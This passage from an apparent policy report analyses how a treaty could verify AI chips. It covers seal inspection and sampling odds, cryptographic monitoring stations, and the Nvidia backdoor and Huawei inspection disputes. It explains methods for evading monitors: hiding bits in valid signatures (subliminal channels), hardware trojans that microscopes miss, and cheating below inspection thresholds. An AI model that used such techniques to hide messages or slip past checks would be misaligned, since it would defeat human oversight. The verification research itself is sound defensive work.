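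Combining seals and cameras helps most when they fail for different reasons. If seal checks miss half of all break-ins and cameras miss half, only a quarter escape both, provided the failures are independent. In a data centre they might not be, because the inspected state controls the lighting, the power and the corridor.

### What inspectors could examine

CNAS thought tamper evidence might be enough where occasional physical inspections are possible. It also wrote that controls on chips would need a way to track who owns each chip. The value of physical inspections depends on how much an inspector can learn in an hour beside a rack and how much requires a laboratory.

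| | During a visit | In a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Seal | Serial number, visible damage, fibre pattern | Faint marks of repair or substitution |
| Enclosure | Holes, replaced panels, extra cables, the sensors' log | X-rays and cross-sections of the wall |
| Circuit board | Missing, added or resoldered parts | Hidden parts and connections |
| Chip's identity | Serial number, signed answer to a fresh random number | Whether the circuit that signs is the original one |
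| Inside of the chip | Almost nothing | Images of each layer, compared with the design or another chip |

Fully examining the inside of a chip destroys it, so inspectors could examine only a sample this way. After arriving, they would draw serial numbers at random from the complete list. A technician would move the work off the selected chips, wipe any stored data and remove the chips while the inspectors watched. Both sides would then seal the chips in a container and send them to a laboratory that both could enter. The IAEA already takes samples away, including 565 of nuclear material in 2023.

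At the earlier price of $35,000 per chip, dismantling 300 accelerators would cost $10.5 million. That is 0.3% of the value of a data centre with 100,000 of them, and might be acceptable once a year if the parties shared the cost. The inspected state may care more about keeping the chip design secret, because a laboratory that can find an alteration can also study the design. This matters most for chips that the state designed itself.

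It is also unclear how often a laboratory would detect tampering. The NSA technicians who x-rayed the Moscow embassy's equipment in 1984 had to find a circuit board inside a metal bar, while an altered accelerator might differ from an unaltered one in only a few connections among billions. Baker and colleagues say that how to check whether a scanned chip matches its published design is still an open research problem.

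### How many chips to examine

Suppose that a state has altered a certain share of the chips on the list. A chip that inspectors pick at random will expose the state only if it is an altered one and the examination succeeds, so the chance of exposure per chip is the altered share multiplied by the examination's chance of success. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that one chip reveals nothing. For the state to escape, every chip in the sample has to reveal nothing, so that chance is multiplied by itself once for each chip. Therefore:

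chance of detection = 1 − (1 − altered share × chance that an examination succeeds)^sample size

The table applies this to a sample of 300 when the state has altered 1% of its chips.

| Examinations of altered chips that succeed | Calculation | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ | 95% |
| Half | 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ | 78% |
| One in ten | 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ | 26% |
| None | 1 − 1³⁰⁰ | 0% |

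Inspectors can make up for unreliable examinations by doing more of them. If each examination succeeds half the time, a sample of 600 brings the chance of detection back to 95%.

The sample size inspectors need depends on the share of chips that are altered, not the number, so a state with more chips can hide the same number of altered ones more easily. In the earlier example, 5,000 of 100,000 chips were altered, and a sample of 60 was enough for a 95% chance of detection. If the same 5,000 were among a million chips, inspectors would need to sample about 600, and among ten million about 6,000, even with perfect examinations.

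The calculation also assumes that examinations fail independently. A success rate of one half could mean that inspectors miss half of the altered chips they examine because the traces are faint, in which case the formula holds. But it could also mean there is an even chance that the state has found a method the inspectors cannot recognise at all. Then a sample of 300 gives a 48% chance of detection instead of 78%, and no sample gives more than 50%. Inspectors should therefore vary their methods as well as increase the sample. Taking apart 20 chips in a laboratory in several different ways might be more useful than another 300 quick examinations.

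### Evidence with inspection compared with a stronger shell

If breaking through a chip's shell costs $20,000 and inspectors never check the shells, a state that needs 5,000 chips can break into all of them for $100 million without being detected.

Suppose instead that getting through the shell costs almost nothing, but inspectors examine 60 of the state's 100,000 chips each year and recognise half of the altered ones they pick. If the state alters 5,000 chips, they have a 78% chance of exposing it at the first inspection and a 95% chance of doing so by the second. By the simplest deterrence condition, 78% is enough if the state would lose at least 1.3 times as much from exposure as it would gain from altering the chips. The weak shell with inspections could thus deter a government for which the stronger shell would only have made tampering more expensive.

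The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to complete each possible route to a bomb and inspects the shortest routes most intensively. It counts anything up to two years as "near term". A large AI training run, by contrast, can take just a few months, so if inspectors visited once a year, a state might finish training a model before they examined any chips. Monthly visits with smaller samples would suit AI better, as would sensors that report between visits.

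### Access at short notice

A state that knows the date of an inspection can remove evidence beforehand. Under the IAEA's wider powers, inspectors can enter a location within 24 hours, sometimes with as little as two hours' notice, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. Inspectors used these powers 183 times in 2018, out of 3,011 field verifications.

Inspectors without access to a site cannot check even good seals, as happened in Iran. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that for almost a year it had been unable to enter any of the nuclear facilities affected by the military attacks of June 2025, and that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the declared material there. It had stopped all field verification in the country in February because of the conflict, and by June it had resumed only a routine inspection of the Bushehr power station.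 The IAEA (2026) quotes a reply in which Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" in these conditions.

When a state refuses access, inspectors at least know about it. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can define refusal as a violation in itself, and that inspectors can presume the state is hiding a worse one. This works best in peacetime, because a state under attack has other reasons to keep inspectors away.

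### A complete list of chips

Inspectors can draw a random sample only from the chips they know about. If a state keeps 5,000 AI chips in an undeclared building, examining every declared chip will not reveal them.

The IAEA's older inspection system concentrated on declared facilities, and Baker reports that it repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments then greatly strengthened the system, and the agency now also follows up tips from national intelligence services. An AI inspectorate would need similar tips, along with records from chip factories and customs.

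### Traces that the state cannot remove

The Los Alamos results make this the most doubtful requirement, at least for ordinary seals. Johnston argues that these seals detect intrusion well enough, but that their main weakness is in preserving the evidence while the intruder is alone with it.

The team instead used what it called "anti-evidence". The seal stores a secret code from the start and erases it as soon as anyone opens the container. Inspectors expect to find the code, so an intruder would have to restore the erased code rather than hide signs of the break-in. The chance of guessing a four-byte code is 1 in 4.3 billion. The team built working prototypes, one of them from less than $8 worth of parts.

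Bank modules can erase their keys when someone tampers with them, and a cover can be made to lose its key when someone drills through it. Accelerators could be enclosed in the same way. An enclosure that had lost its key could no longer sign answers for an inspector, so a state could not rely on a skilled repair to hide the break-in. It could still look for a way in that does not trigger the erasure.

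Anti-evidence also lets headquarters check the inspectors. They have to report the code, which they can get only by examining the seal. An inspector who let the buyer entertain them instead of doing the inspection would have no code to report.

### Accidents and cheating

Some seals will break by accident. If accidents break 1% of seals each year (an invented rate), inspectors should expect about 14 broken seals a year in a data centre with 1,389 sealed racks. Accidents alone would break 24 or more in fewer than one year in a hundred, so the parties could agree in advance that 24 or more broken seals in a year would trigger a wider investigation.

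But a state could cheat below that threshold. If it broke five extra seals a year and blamed accidents, it would usually escape the investigation and gain access to 360 chips each time. Under a better rule, inspectors would examine the chips behind every broken seal, whatever the explanation, so the state would gain little from a plausible excuse. If accidents became too common, inspectors could also require new enclosures without accusing anyone.

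The rule has to exist before the first dispute, because otherwise each government will judge an ambiguous mark by what it already thinks of the other. People who look for tampering also tend to find too much of it. In another Los Alamos experiment, volunteers looked for counterfeits among impressions that modern brass seals had left in clay. They knew that counterfeits were rare but still reported far too many.

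### Why export enforcement has less to work with

A treaty can give inspectors a right of entry. Export enforcement usually concerns private companies in other countries, where a US officer cannot enter a data centre at will and may need consent from both the owner and the host government. Without powers like the IAEA's, a smuggler is more likely to have enough warning to prepare for a visit.

The list of chips is also less reliable, because it begins with what the exporter believed about the buyer, which in the smuggling cases was allegedly false from the start. Nobody fitted seals when the servers arrived, so an officer who visits later has no earlier record to check them against.

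Staffing makes all of this harder. At the IAEA's pace of about 11 visits per inspector, checking a hypothetical 1,000 private data centres twice a year would take about 175 inspectors. Other staff would be needed too. The IAEA's safeguards department, which includes its inspectors, had 858 staff in 2022. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting AI data centres under a treaty would cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less, which governments might accept for an agreement they considered vital. It would be a heavy burden for the Commerce Department, whose officers also have to police other exports, from aircraft parts to machine tools. In the Super Micro case, the department's officer arrived in December 2025, months after the real servers had allegedly gone to China.

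Export enforcement has the advantage that it can act on weaker evidence, since the department can refuse the next licence without proving a crime. The examination is also much easier, because the officer only needs to know whether a working chip is there, not whether someone has altered its circuits. Smugglers also tend to divert far more than 1% of a shipment. If 90% of the servers in a warehouse are dummies, an officer who has two randomly chosen ones switched on has a 99% chance of finding at least one dummy.

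## Monitoring equipment that two rival states must trust

Inspectors cannot stay all year, so a treaty may also need equipment that keeps reporting between their visits. The inspecting party worries that the inspected state will falsify the readings, and the inspected state worries that the equipment will secretly transmit more information than the treaty allows. American engineers began working on this problem in the 1960s, while designing equipment to monitor a ban on nuclear tests.

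### Seismometers on the other side's territory

A seismometer inside a country can detect smaller underground nuclear explosions there than one abroad can. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, therefore developed seismic stations that could work unattended on another state's territory. *Sandia’s FACT Site* describes an early Unmanned Seismic Observatory that could detect tampering. In the late 1970s, during negotiations on further limits to underground testing, Sandia fielded a successor in less than 18 months, according to its *Verification of Arms Control Treaties*. Sandia then deployed a test network in 1981 and 1982 to see how the equipment performed over long periods.

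Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, studied how both sides could trust the data from a monitoring station. *How to Insure that Data Acquired to Verify Treaty Compliance are Trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) describes a solution that took nearly two decades to develop. Simmons assumed that the station itself was sound and that a cheat could only manipulate its data, for example by forging or altering a record or resending an old one. Keeping people out of the station was a separate problem.

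### From encryption to shared control

The simplest approach is for the station to encrypt its data with a key that only the inspecting party knows, but encryption alone doesn't prevent forgery. Simmons, in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, gives the example of an encrypted message that can mean only "buy" or "sell". An opponent who cannot read the message can still reverse its meaning by replacing it with the other possible encrypted message. A state could do the same to reports from a station that sent only "explosion" or "no explosion".

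The usual remedy is to include something in the message that the receiver expects to find there. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives an example in which the sender adds 16 zeros to a 48-bit message and encrypts all 64 bits together. An encrypted message made up by a forger has only a 1 in 65,536 chance of decrypting to something that ends in 16 zeros.

This would satisfy the inspecting party, but the inspected state would see only an unreadable stream of data leaving its territory. The next approach was to let the inspected state read the messages. In ordinary encryption the same key encrypts and decrypts, so a state that had the key in advance could forge data. The inspecting party would therefore have to hand over each key only after the station had sent the message. The inspected state could then check the message, but any secret information in it would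 already have left the country.

Public-key cryptography, which attestation also relies on, removed this delay. The station signs each message with a secret key. The inspected state can use the matching public key to read and check the message before passing it on, but cannot forge one. Omura, in *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications*, explains that a signature should also depend on a time stamp, so that nobody can reuse it. Otherwise a state could test a bomb and submit the signed record from an earlier day when there was no test.

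If the inspecting party supplied the signing equipment, it might have kept a copy of the secret key, which would let it forge evidence of an explosion. The inspected state could also dismiss a genuine record as a forgery, and other governments would have no way to tell who was lying.

In Simmons's final solution, the parties share control. The data passes through two or more authentication systems in turn, and each party trusts only the one it contributed. For example, one device from each state could sign every record. Simmons concluded that nobody could forge a record without every party's cooperation, and that no party acting alone could cast doubt on the records. If a state deliberately published its own key, for instance, the other signatures would still be valid. The parties could also prove to outsiders that a record was genuine.

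He called this a complete technical solution, but it is complete only if the equipment is sound. The signatures show only that nobody has changed a reading since the devices signed it, so they wouldn't reveal that the seismometer had measured the ground incorrectly.

Later systems adopted much of this approach. States set up a network of about 300 stations to detect nuclear tests worldwide, according to Baker. Draelos, in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key authentication for the network because so many states were involved. With a single shared key, every state that could check the data could also forge it. Brotz (2019), in *CoCIM Data Authentication*, describes a more recent Sandia design for door switches, motion detectors and cameras. The sensors sign all data at the source and number every message, inside an enclosure that destroys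 the signing key if it detects tampering.

### A hidden message in a valid signature

Simmons also discovered that a signature could itself carry secret information. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a scheme the United States was considering in 1978 to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The scheme's reports would carry signatures that the Soviets could check but the Americans could not forge.

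The trick works when a message has more than one valid signature. In a simplified version of one real type of signature, a signature is valid if dividing its square by 77 leaves the message as the remainder. Suppose the message is 15.

- 13 × 13 = 169, which leaves 15.
- 20 × 20 = 400, which also leaves 15.

Both signatures are valid for the same message. The Soviet designers could have the equipment send 13 to mean a secret 0 and 20 to mean a secret 1. The Americans would check the signature, find the expected message and let it through. With a number as small as 77, anyone can find both signatures by trial and error. In a real scheme the number has hundreds of digits, and the Americans could not find the second signature without knowing the number's factors, so they would not know that the equipment could send either one.

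Simmons presented the idea in 1983 as a story about two prisoners who plan an escape through letters that the warden reads. He called the hidden route a subliminal channel. In its original form, each hidden bit removed one bit of protection against forgery. In the example with 16 zeros, one hidden bit would double a forger's chance of success to 1 in 32,768.

Simmons then found two signature schemes in which hidden messages cost nothing, because the signatures had unused space about as long as the message itself. Another mathematician broke one of these schemes within about a week of the presentation. The other, ElGamal's, uses a fresh random number for every signature. The signature has two parts, and they satisfy this equation if both sides are divided by a certain number and only the remainders are compared:

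message = signing key × first part + random number × second part

A cheat can replace the random number with a secret message. An accomplice who has the signing key knows everything else in the equation and can solve for the secret message. For example, suppose the equation uses remainders after division by 22, the signed message is 10, the signing key is 7, and the two parts of the signature are 11 and 17. The secret message is 9, because 7 × 11 + 9 × 17 = 230, which leaves a remainder of 10. By 1998, Simmons reported, the most popular signature schemes could potentially hide a couple of hundred bits per signature.

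A slower method works even if the accomplice doesn't have the signing key. *The Newton Channel*, by Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, explains that the equipment can keep generating valid signatures until one happens to contain the right hidden bits. Hiding ten bits, enough to single out one of 1,000 silos, takes about 1,000 attempts on average, which is little work for a computer.

The missile plans gave American officials reason to fear equipment they could not fully examine. Anderson and colleagues report that an early design for treaty equipment could have revealed a sensor's location through a subliminal channel, which could have helped the Soviet Union carry out a first strike. The officials could have read every message and checked every signature without noticing anything wrong.

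The same problem could affect attestation by AI chips. If a chip hid ten bits in each signed answer to a foreign inspector, it could leak a 256-bit secret key in 26 answers, or less than a month at one answer a day. An AI model with a trillion 16-bit parameters contains 16 trillion bits, so even 100,000 chips that each leaked ten bits a day would need about 44,000 years to leak it. Hidden bits therefore mainly threaten short secrets such as keys and locations, although a stolen key might help a spy steal the model another way.

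Some signature schemes allow only one valid signature per message, which closes this channel. The equipment could still hide information in the timing of its messages or in the last digits of a reading, which normally look like random noise. The inspected state could forward the messages at fixed times and round the readings, but rounding might remove details that the inspecting party needs to recognise a small explosion.

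### A yes or no about a warhead

Warhead inspections are harder because even accurate measurements are secret. The radiation from a warhead can reveal details of its design, but inspectors who see no measurements could be fooled by a fake. An information barrier is a device that takes the secret measurements, analyses them internally and shows only "yes" or "no". The inspected state has to be sure that the device reveals nothing else, and the inspecting party has to be sure that it would not show "yes" for a fake.

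In the UK–Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, the two countries developed an information barrier to check for weapons-grade plutonium. Britain has nuclear weapons, while Norway has promised not to acquire them and must not learn how to build one. They designed the barrier together because neither could be expected to trust a device that the other had built alone.

Treaties in force have relied on simpler equipment. Under New START, which limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors could only count neutrons, mainly to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* that checks on the equipment were mostly functional tests. Inspectors confirmed that the detector responded to a known radioactive source, but there was little or no testing for tampering with the counter's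 software.

Equipment can pass a functional test even if it is rigged to behave differently later. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A rigged neutron counter could likewise work normally with the test source and undercount during an inspection. Even so, Baker found no known major failure of New START's verification system. Inspectors needed little from the counters and could also rely on satellites, declarations and their own visits.

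In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser reduced the risk of hidden functions by building a warhead detector around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple II home computer. The chip's designers could hardly have planted a backdoor for a warhead inspection more than 40 years later. The 6502 also has only about 3,500 transistors (the tiny switches that make up a chip), and enthusiasts have mapped them from photographs. Someone could sell a modern counterfeit in an old package, but examining a chip this simple is manageable.

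Other researchers have tried to protect the secrets without electronics. I-Connect007's *How to Dismantle a Nuclear Bomb* describes an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which neutrons pass through both the object and a filter that scrambles the measurement. This is like weighing two closed suitcases after adding the same secret weight to each. If the totals match, the suitcases weigh the same, but nobody learns how much. Inspectors could use this method to compare a warhead with one they already accept as genuine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* describes a related method that also protects the measurements without electronics or software. With either method, inspectors don't have to trust a computer with the secret, but they still need a genuine warhead for comparison and some confidence in the instrument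 that records the result.

### Choosing which units to use and which to take apart

Where electronics are necessary, the two sides can use random selection to make cheating risky. One version works like this:

1. Both sides agree on a design.
2. The inspected state builds ten identical units. It can then be fairly sure that none of them will leak its secrets.
3. The inspecting party picks one at random for the inspection and four others to take apart. The remaining five are spares.
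4. Both sides guard the chosen unit until the inspection is over.

The inspecting party cannot take the chosen unit apart afterwards, because it may still contain secret measurements, so it has to discover any cheating from the other four. When the inspected state builds the units, it doesn't know which will be used and which will be taken apart. If it alters some of them to show "yes" for a fake warhead, it succeeds only if the inspecting party uses an altered unit and takes apart four unaltered ones. The table assumes that taking a unit apart always reveals an alteration.

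| Altered units out of ten | Chance that the cheating works undetected | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 11% | 67% |
| 3 | 8% | 83% |
| 5 | 2% | 98% |

These are bad odds for a state that fears exposure, because even its best choice, altering two units, is six times as likely to expose it as to succeed. Taking apart more of the ten units would make the odds worse and would cost little if the device were simple.

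If the inspecting party cannot recognise an alteration, though, the inspected state can alter all ten units and succeed every time. The same is true if every unit contains a chip with the same hidden function from the factory. Random selection therefore depends on a reliable way to examine the units.

### Chips with billions of transistors

An H100 has about 80 billion transistors. At one transistor per second, a person could check a 6502 processor in an hour but would need about 2,500 years for an H100. Automated microscopes work much faster, but pictures of the wiring may not be enough. Researchers have shown how to make a hardware trojan by changing the chemical treatment of existing transistors, without adding transistors or altering the layout.

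Decades of work on treaty equipment have not produced an accepted method for proving that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities. Tests can reveal flaws, but a system that passes may still have flaws they missed. An inspected state could therefore reasonably refuse to let a foreign-made chip handle its secrets, and China has raised similar concerns about Nvidia's chips. An inspecting party would have as much reason to doubt signed reports from a chip made by the inspected state.

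Recent research has improved the tests. In differential fuzz testing, engineers feed large numbers of unusual inputs to a suspect device and a reference device and compare the responses. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's page *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* lists a January 2026 paper that applies the method to instruments for measuring gamma rays. The method checks much more than whether a detector responds to a test source, and it could reveal careless tampering or a hidden function that affects many inputs.

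A carefully designed trojan is much harder to find. If it activates only when it receives one particular 64-bit number, a year of testing at a billion random inputs per second would have about a 0.2% chance of triggering it. The comparison would also fail if both devices came from the same compromised factory.

Old processors are also too slow to examine all the data a modern AI chip exchanges with its server. A 6502 running at one million cycles per second can handle at most about one megabyte per second. An H100 can exchange up to 128 gigabytes per second with its server's main processor, about 128,000 times as much. The 6502 could still watch a cabinet door or check a small sample of the data.

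A simple device could also sign an accelerator's reports, but like a separately certified key chip, it would sign false reports as well as true ones. Some recent designs for AI data centres therefore treat the accelerators as untrusted and have each side check the accelerators' work with its own equipment.

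## China's suspicion of backdoors in Nvidia chips

Fear of hidden functions in foreign equipment has already caused a dispute over AI chips. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in its H20. Nvidia designed the H20, a slower relative of its H100 accelerator, for sale in China under US export rules.

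### The summons and the denial

TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) quotes the regulator's reasons for the summons. US lawmakers had called for tracking and location functions on exported chips, and American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The CAC asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents. A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*.

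At that point the Chip Security Act was only a bill. The White House and members of both houses of Congress had proposed location verification, but no rule or technical requirements existed, according to *Nvidia urges US against location verification, reiterates its chips have no backdoors* (2025), a Reuters report carried by BusinessLIVE.

Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. On 5 August it published a longer denial in English and Chinese, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which says its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia also used the post to press policymakers in Washington to drop the idea of building such controls into chips, calling the controls a "gift to hackers and hostile actors".

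The CAC may have had motives other than security. The summons came two days after Reuters reported that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20s, worth about $3.6 billion, from its manufacturer, and just after US–China trade talks in Sweden. Today Headline's *China fears Nvidia chips could track, trace and shut down its AIs* reports that some commentators thought strong demand for the H20 might hurt sales of Huawei's AI chips. The CAC could have issued the same notice to gain leverage in negotiations or to protect Huawei, even if it was not worried about security.

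### Evidence and suspicion

| Public evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US bills and a White House proposal | Some American officials wanted chips to report their location | Whether Nvidia had built this into the H20 |
| Experts' statements that the technology is mature | Nvidia could probably build it | Whether it had |
| Encrypted areas on Nvidia's chips, which the Chinese columnist Wang Xinxi mentions | Outsiders cannot examine everything on the chip | What those areas contain |
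| Nvidia's denial | The company says it built no backdoor | Whether this is true, and whether anyone else altered the chips |

None of this is evidence that anyone has found a backdoor. The CAC's notice, as quoted, cites no laboratory test, suspicious code or unexplained network traffic. Chinese experts also spoke of backdoors as a possibility. In CTILS's *Experts* (2025), Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, discussed what would happen "if Nvidia's chips really have backdoor risks".

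If China had found a backdoor, it would have had good reason to publish the finding, which would have embarrassed Washington and helped Chinese chipmakers. It published no such finding, which is modest evidence that it had found nothing by then. The evidence isn't stronger because an intelligence service might keep a backdoor secret to use it itself.

Nvidia's denial cannot settle the matter either, because Nvidia might not know if its chips contained a backdoor. Another Chinese commentator, citing the chairman of the security company Qihoo 360, argued that someone could insert malicious code while a chip was being manufactured, packaged or tested.

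A chip that has no backdoor today could also get one later. Secure boot accepts firmware that Nvidia has signed, so Nvidia could add a hidden function in an update, by choice or because the US government compelled it. An owner could refuse all updates but would then miss security fixes.

### Purchases and official statements since 2025

The summons did not end trade in Nvidia's chips. The United States approved export licences for the more powerful H200 in December 2025, which left the decision to Chinese authorities. By March 2026 they had begun to allow imports, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the first Chinese orders were appearing, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*. Beijing would probably not have allowed these imports if it had been sure that the chips contained an American off switch, although it might have accepted the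 risk for some commercial users.

Sales never recovered much. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Nvidia described its revenue from Chinese data centres as near zero in August 2026. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*. US licensing, Chinese import policy and competition from Huawei could all have contributed, so the sales figures are weak evidence of how much buyers feared a backdoor. Chinese companies that paid smugglers a premium for Nvidia servers evidently did not fear one enough to avoid buying them.

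Chinese officials have continued to attack US chip policy, but mostly on other grounds.

- **April 2026:** After a House committee advanced several bills on chips and export controls, the commerce ministry said they would "severely undermine the international economic and trade order", according to TimesLIVE's *China criticises US chip equipment bill in run-up to Beijing talks* (2026). The main target was the Match Act, which would pressure US allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment.
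- **July 2026:** Beijing denounced a plan to put three chip measures into the annual US defence bill as a threat to global supply chains, Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) lists the three as the Chip Security Act, the Match Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more say over chip exports.
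- **November 2026:** The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called new US limits on remote access to chips "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", in the words of Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).
- **December 2026:** Huang told the Senate on 3 December that he believed smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips to China. Guo replied the next day that China opposed turning economic and technological issues into political and security ones, according to JawaPos' *Pemerintah Tiongkok Respons Kesaksian Jensen Huang, Tolak Isu Teknologi Jadi Keamanan*.

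These statements treat the Chip Security Act as one trade restriction among several. The CAC's July 2025 notice still appears to be the clearest official Chinese objection to location tracking itself. Beijing has campaigned harder against the Match Act, perhaps because losing access to chipmaking equipment would hurt Chinese industry more.

### Why a treaty would inherit the suspicion

Sixteen months after the summons, Nvidia required neoclouds outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, partly to support audits by the US Commerce Department, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. Customers install the software knowingly, so it is not a backdoor, but it shows that the CAC was right to think tracking was technically possible. It also gives Chinese officials an example of Nvidia collecting data for the US government.

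Suppose the two countries later agreed to limit AI training, and the United States proposed using the same signing keys and software to verify the agreement. China could object that American officials had chosen what the system reports, that an American company would run the servers, and that only that company could sign updates. Even if China examined one version of the firmware, it would not know what the next version would do.

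The data could also serve both treaty verification and export enforcement. A treaty inspector needs a complete list of chips, but some chips in China were smuggled in. If China declared them, US prosecutors could use the serial numbers to trace the sellers, and the Commerce Department could punish the buyers. If China left them out, it would be breaking the treaty from the first day. The parties would need an amnesty or a rule that kept treaty data away from export enforcement, and China would have to trust the United States to honor either one.

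Supporters of hardware verification can reasonably reply that chips could use a function that only reports. If no incoming message can change what the accelerator does, a flaw in this function might leak information but should not let a foreign government shut down a data centre. The inspected state could also read every report before passing it on, though signatures could still carry hidden messages.

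Another reply is to combine shared control, as in Simmons's solution for seismic stations, with an open design like FlexHEG's. A small security processor does not need the most advanced factory, so each state could manufacture its own. These proposals deal well with who controls the rules and updates, but they still need a way to check that the finished chip matches the design everyone approved.

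### Ten years of inspecting Huawei

While China suspected Nvidia's chips, British officials worried about what Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, might have put in the equipment that British telephone companies used. In November 2010, Huawei opened a laboratory in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* describes how the laboratory worked.

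Huawei owned the centre, but permanent staff needed the same security clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, oversaw the technical work, and outside auditors checked each year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering. Huawei supplied the source code, the human-readable form of its software. In 2019, about 40 staff completed 42 evaluations of individual products and four of larger network systems.

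The oversight board's confidence fell as the inspectors learned more. In its *2016 Annual Report*, the board was satisfied that the centre's work had sufficiently mitigated the risks to national security. In its *2017 Annual Report*, it could offer only "limited assurance" for 2017–18, and it said the same for 2019.

- **Too many versions.** Britain's four mobile operators used five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, so the inspectors had to analyse different code for each operator.
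- **Matching code to products.** Source code is useful to an inspector only if it produced the software in the equipment. By the end of 2019, nine years after the centre opened, it had confirmed this match for eight product builds. Huawei treated each match as a special project, so the NCSC doubted that it would last.
- **Basic mistakes.** The inspectors kept finding serious flaws, including default passwords and weak cryptography. When Huawei fixed one set of critical flaws, it introduced another major one.
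- **Slow replacement.** Many circuit boards relied on an old operating system, and operators and Huawei had replaced or updated only 17% of them by December 2019.

The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused these defects, but they were still dangerous because an attacker can use an accidental flaw as easily as a deliberate one. A programmer could also disguise a backdoor as an ordinary mistake, especially among so many real ones. Inspection gave Britain a much better understanding of its risks and got many flaws fixed, but it did not settle whether Huawei could be trusted.

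The *Annual Report 2021* recorded progress on individual problems, including eight more matched builds, but found that Huawei's engineering had not improved overall to the standard the NCSC expected. It also said that the NCSC must be free to choose which products to examine, after a contractual problem had limited that choice in practice. Huawei missed the agreed deadline for six of the nine pieces of hardware the centre requested that year. The board found that this did no harm, but a company with something to hide could use such delays to prepare a clean sample.

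Politics then reduced the centre's role. New US sanctions forced Huawei to change its components, and the NCSC doubted that it could still provide enough assurance for some products. In July 2020, the British government decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks by 2027.

China could ask Nvidia for a similar centre, and Nvidia would have a commercial reason to agree if it wanted the market back. But Chinese inspectors would have a harder job than the British centre, which worked mainly on software and already expected to need more staff and skill to examine Huawei's replacement hardware. An accelerator's circuits could hide a function that reading all of its source code would not reveal.

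### Finding a change in the silicon

The hardware trojans that are hardest to see change only the transistors' chemical treatment, or doping, and leave the wiring alone. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker et al., 2013) applied this idea to a design based on Intel's random number generator. In one example, the trojan cut the unpredictable part of each number from 128 bits to 32, few enough for an attacker to guess. The generator still passed its built-in test, and keys made from its numbers would look normal to their owner.

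*Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) says that powerful microscopes can in theory reveal such changes, but that this is extremely difficult in practice for large, advanced chips. It adds that measuring a chip's power use or other physical signals is a poor substitute, because these methods typically miss a trojan more than 10,000 times smaller than the whole circuit. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so that limit is 8 million, enough for more than 2,000 copies of the 6502 processor in the warhead detector.

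Most trojans would change the chip's layout, and microscopes are better at finding those. Puschner and colleagues (2023) tested this on chips from four manufacturing generations (nominal feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres). One team made 40 small changes to the design files so that they no longer matched the manufactured chips. Another team photographed the chips with an electron microscope and looked for the differences.

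| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Changes found | 37 of 40 |
| Changes missed | 3, all in the 28-nanometre chip |
| Unaltered cells falsely flagged | About 500 of more than 1.5 million |

A "cell" is a ready-made block of transistors that performs a simple logical operation. The false alarm rate was about one in 3,000 cells, which was manageable on these chips but might not be on an accelerator. If an H100 had 8 billion cells (guessing ten transistors per cell), the same rate would produce about 2.7 million false flags. At a minute each, one person would need about 22 years to check them.

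The 37 detections may also overstate how well the method would work against a skilled attacker. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same photographs to see which cells an attacker would choose to swap. In all four generations, the researchers found cells that do different things but look the same in the images. Most of these pairs give opposite outputs, so swapping one for the other turns a "yes" into a "no". The problem was much worse in the 28-nanometre chip. Using only swaps that the images would not reveal, the researchers then designed a trojan for a small open-source processor that would give an attacker privileges the software should deny.

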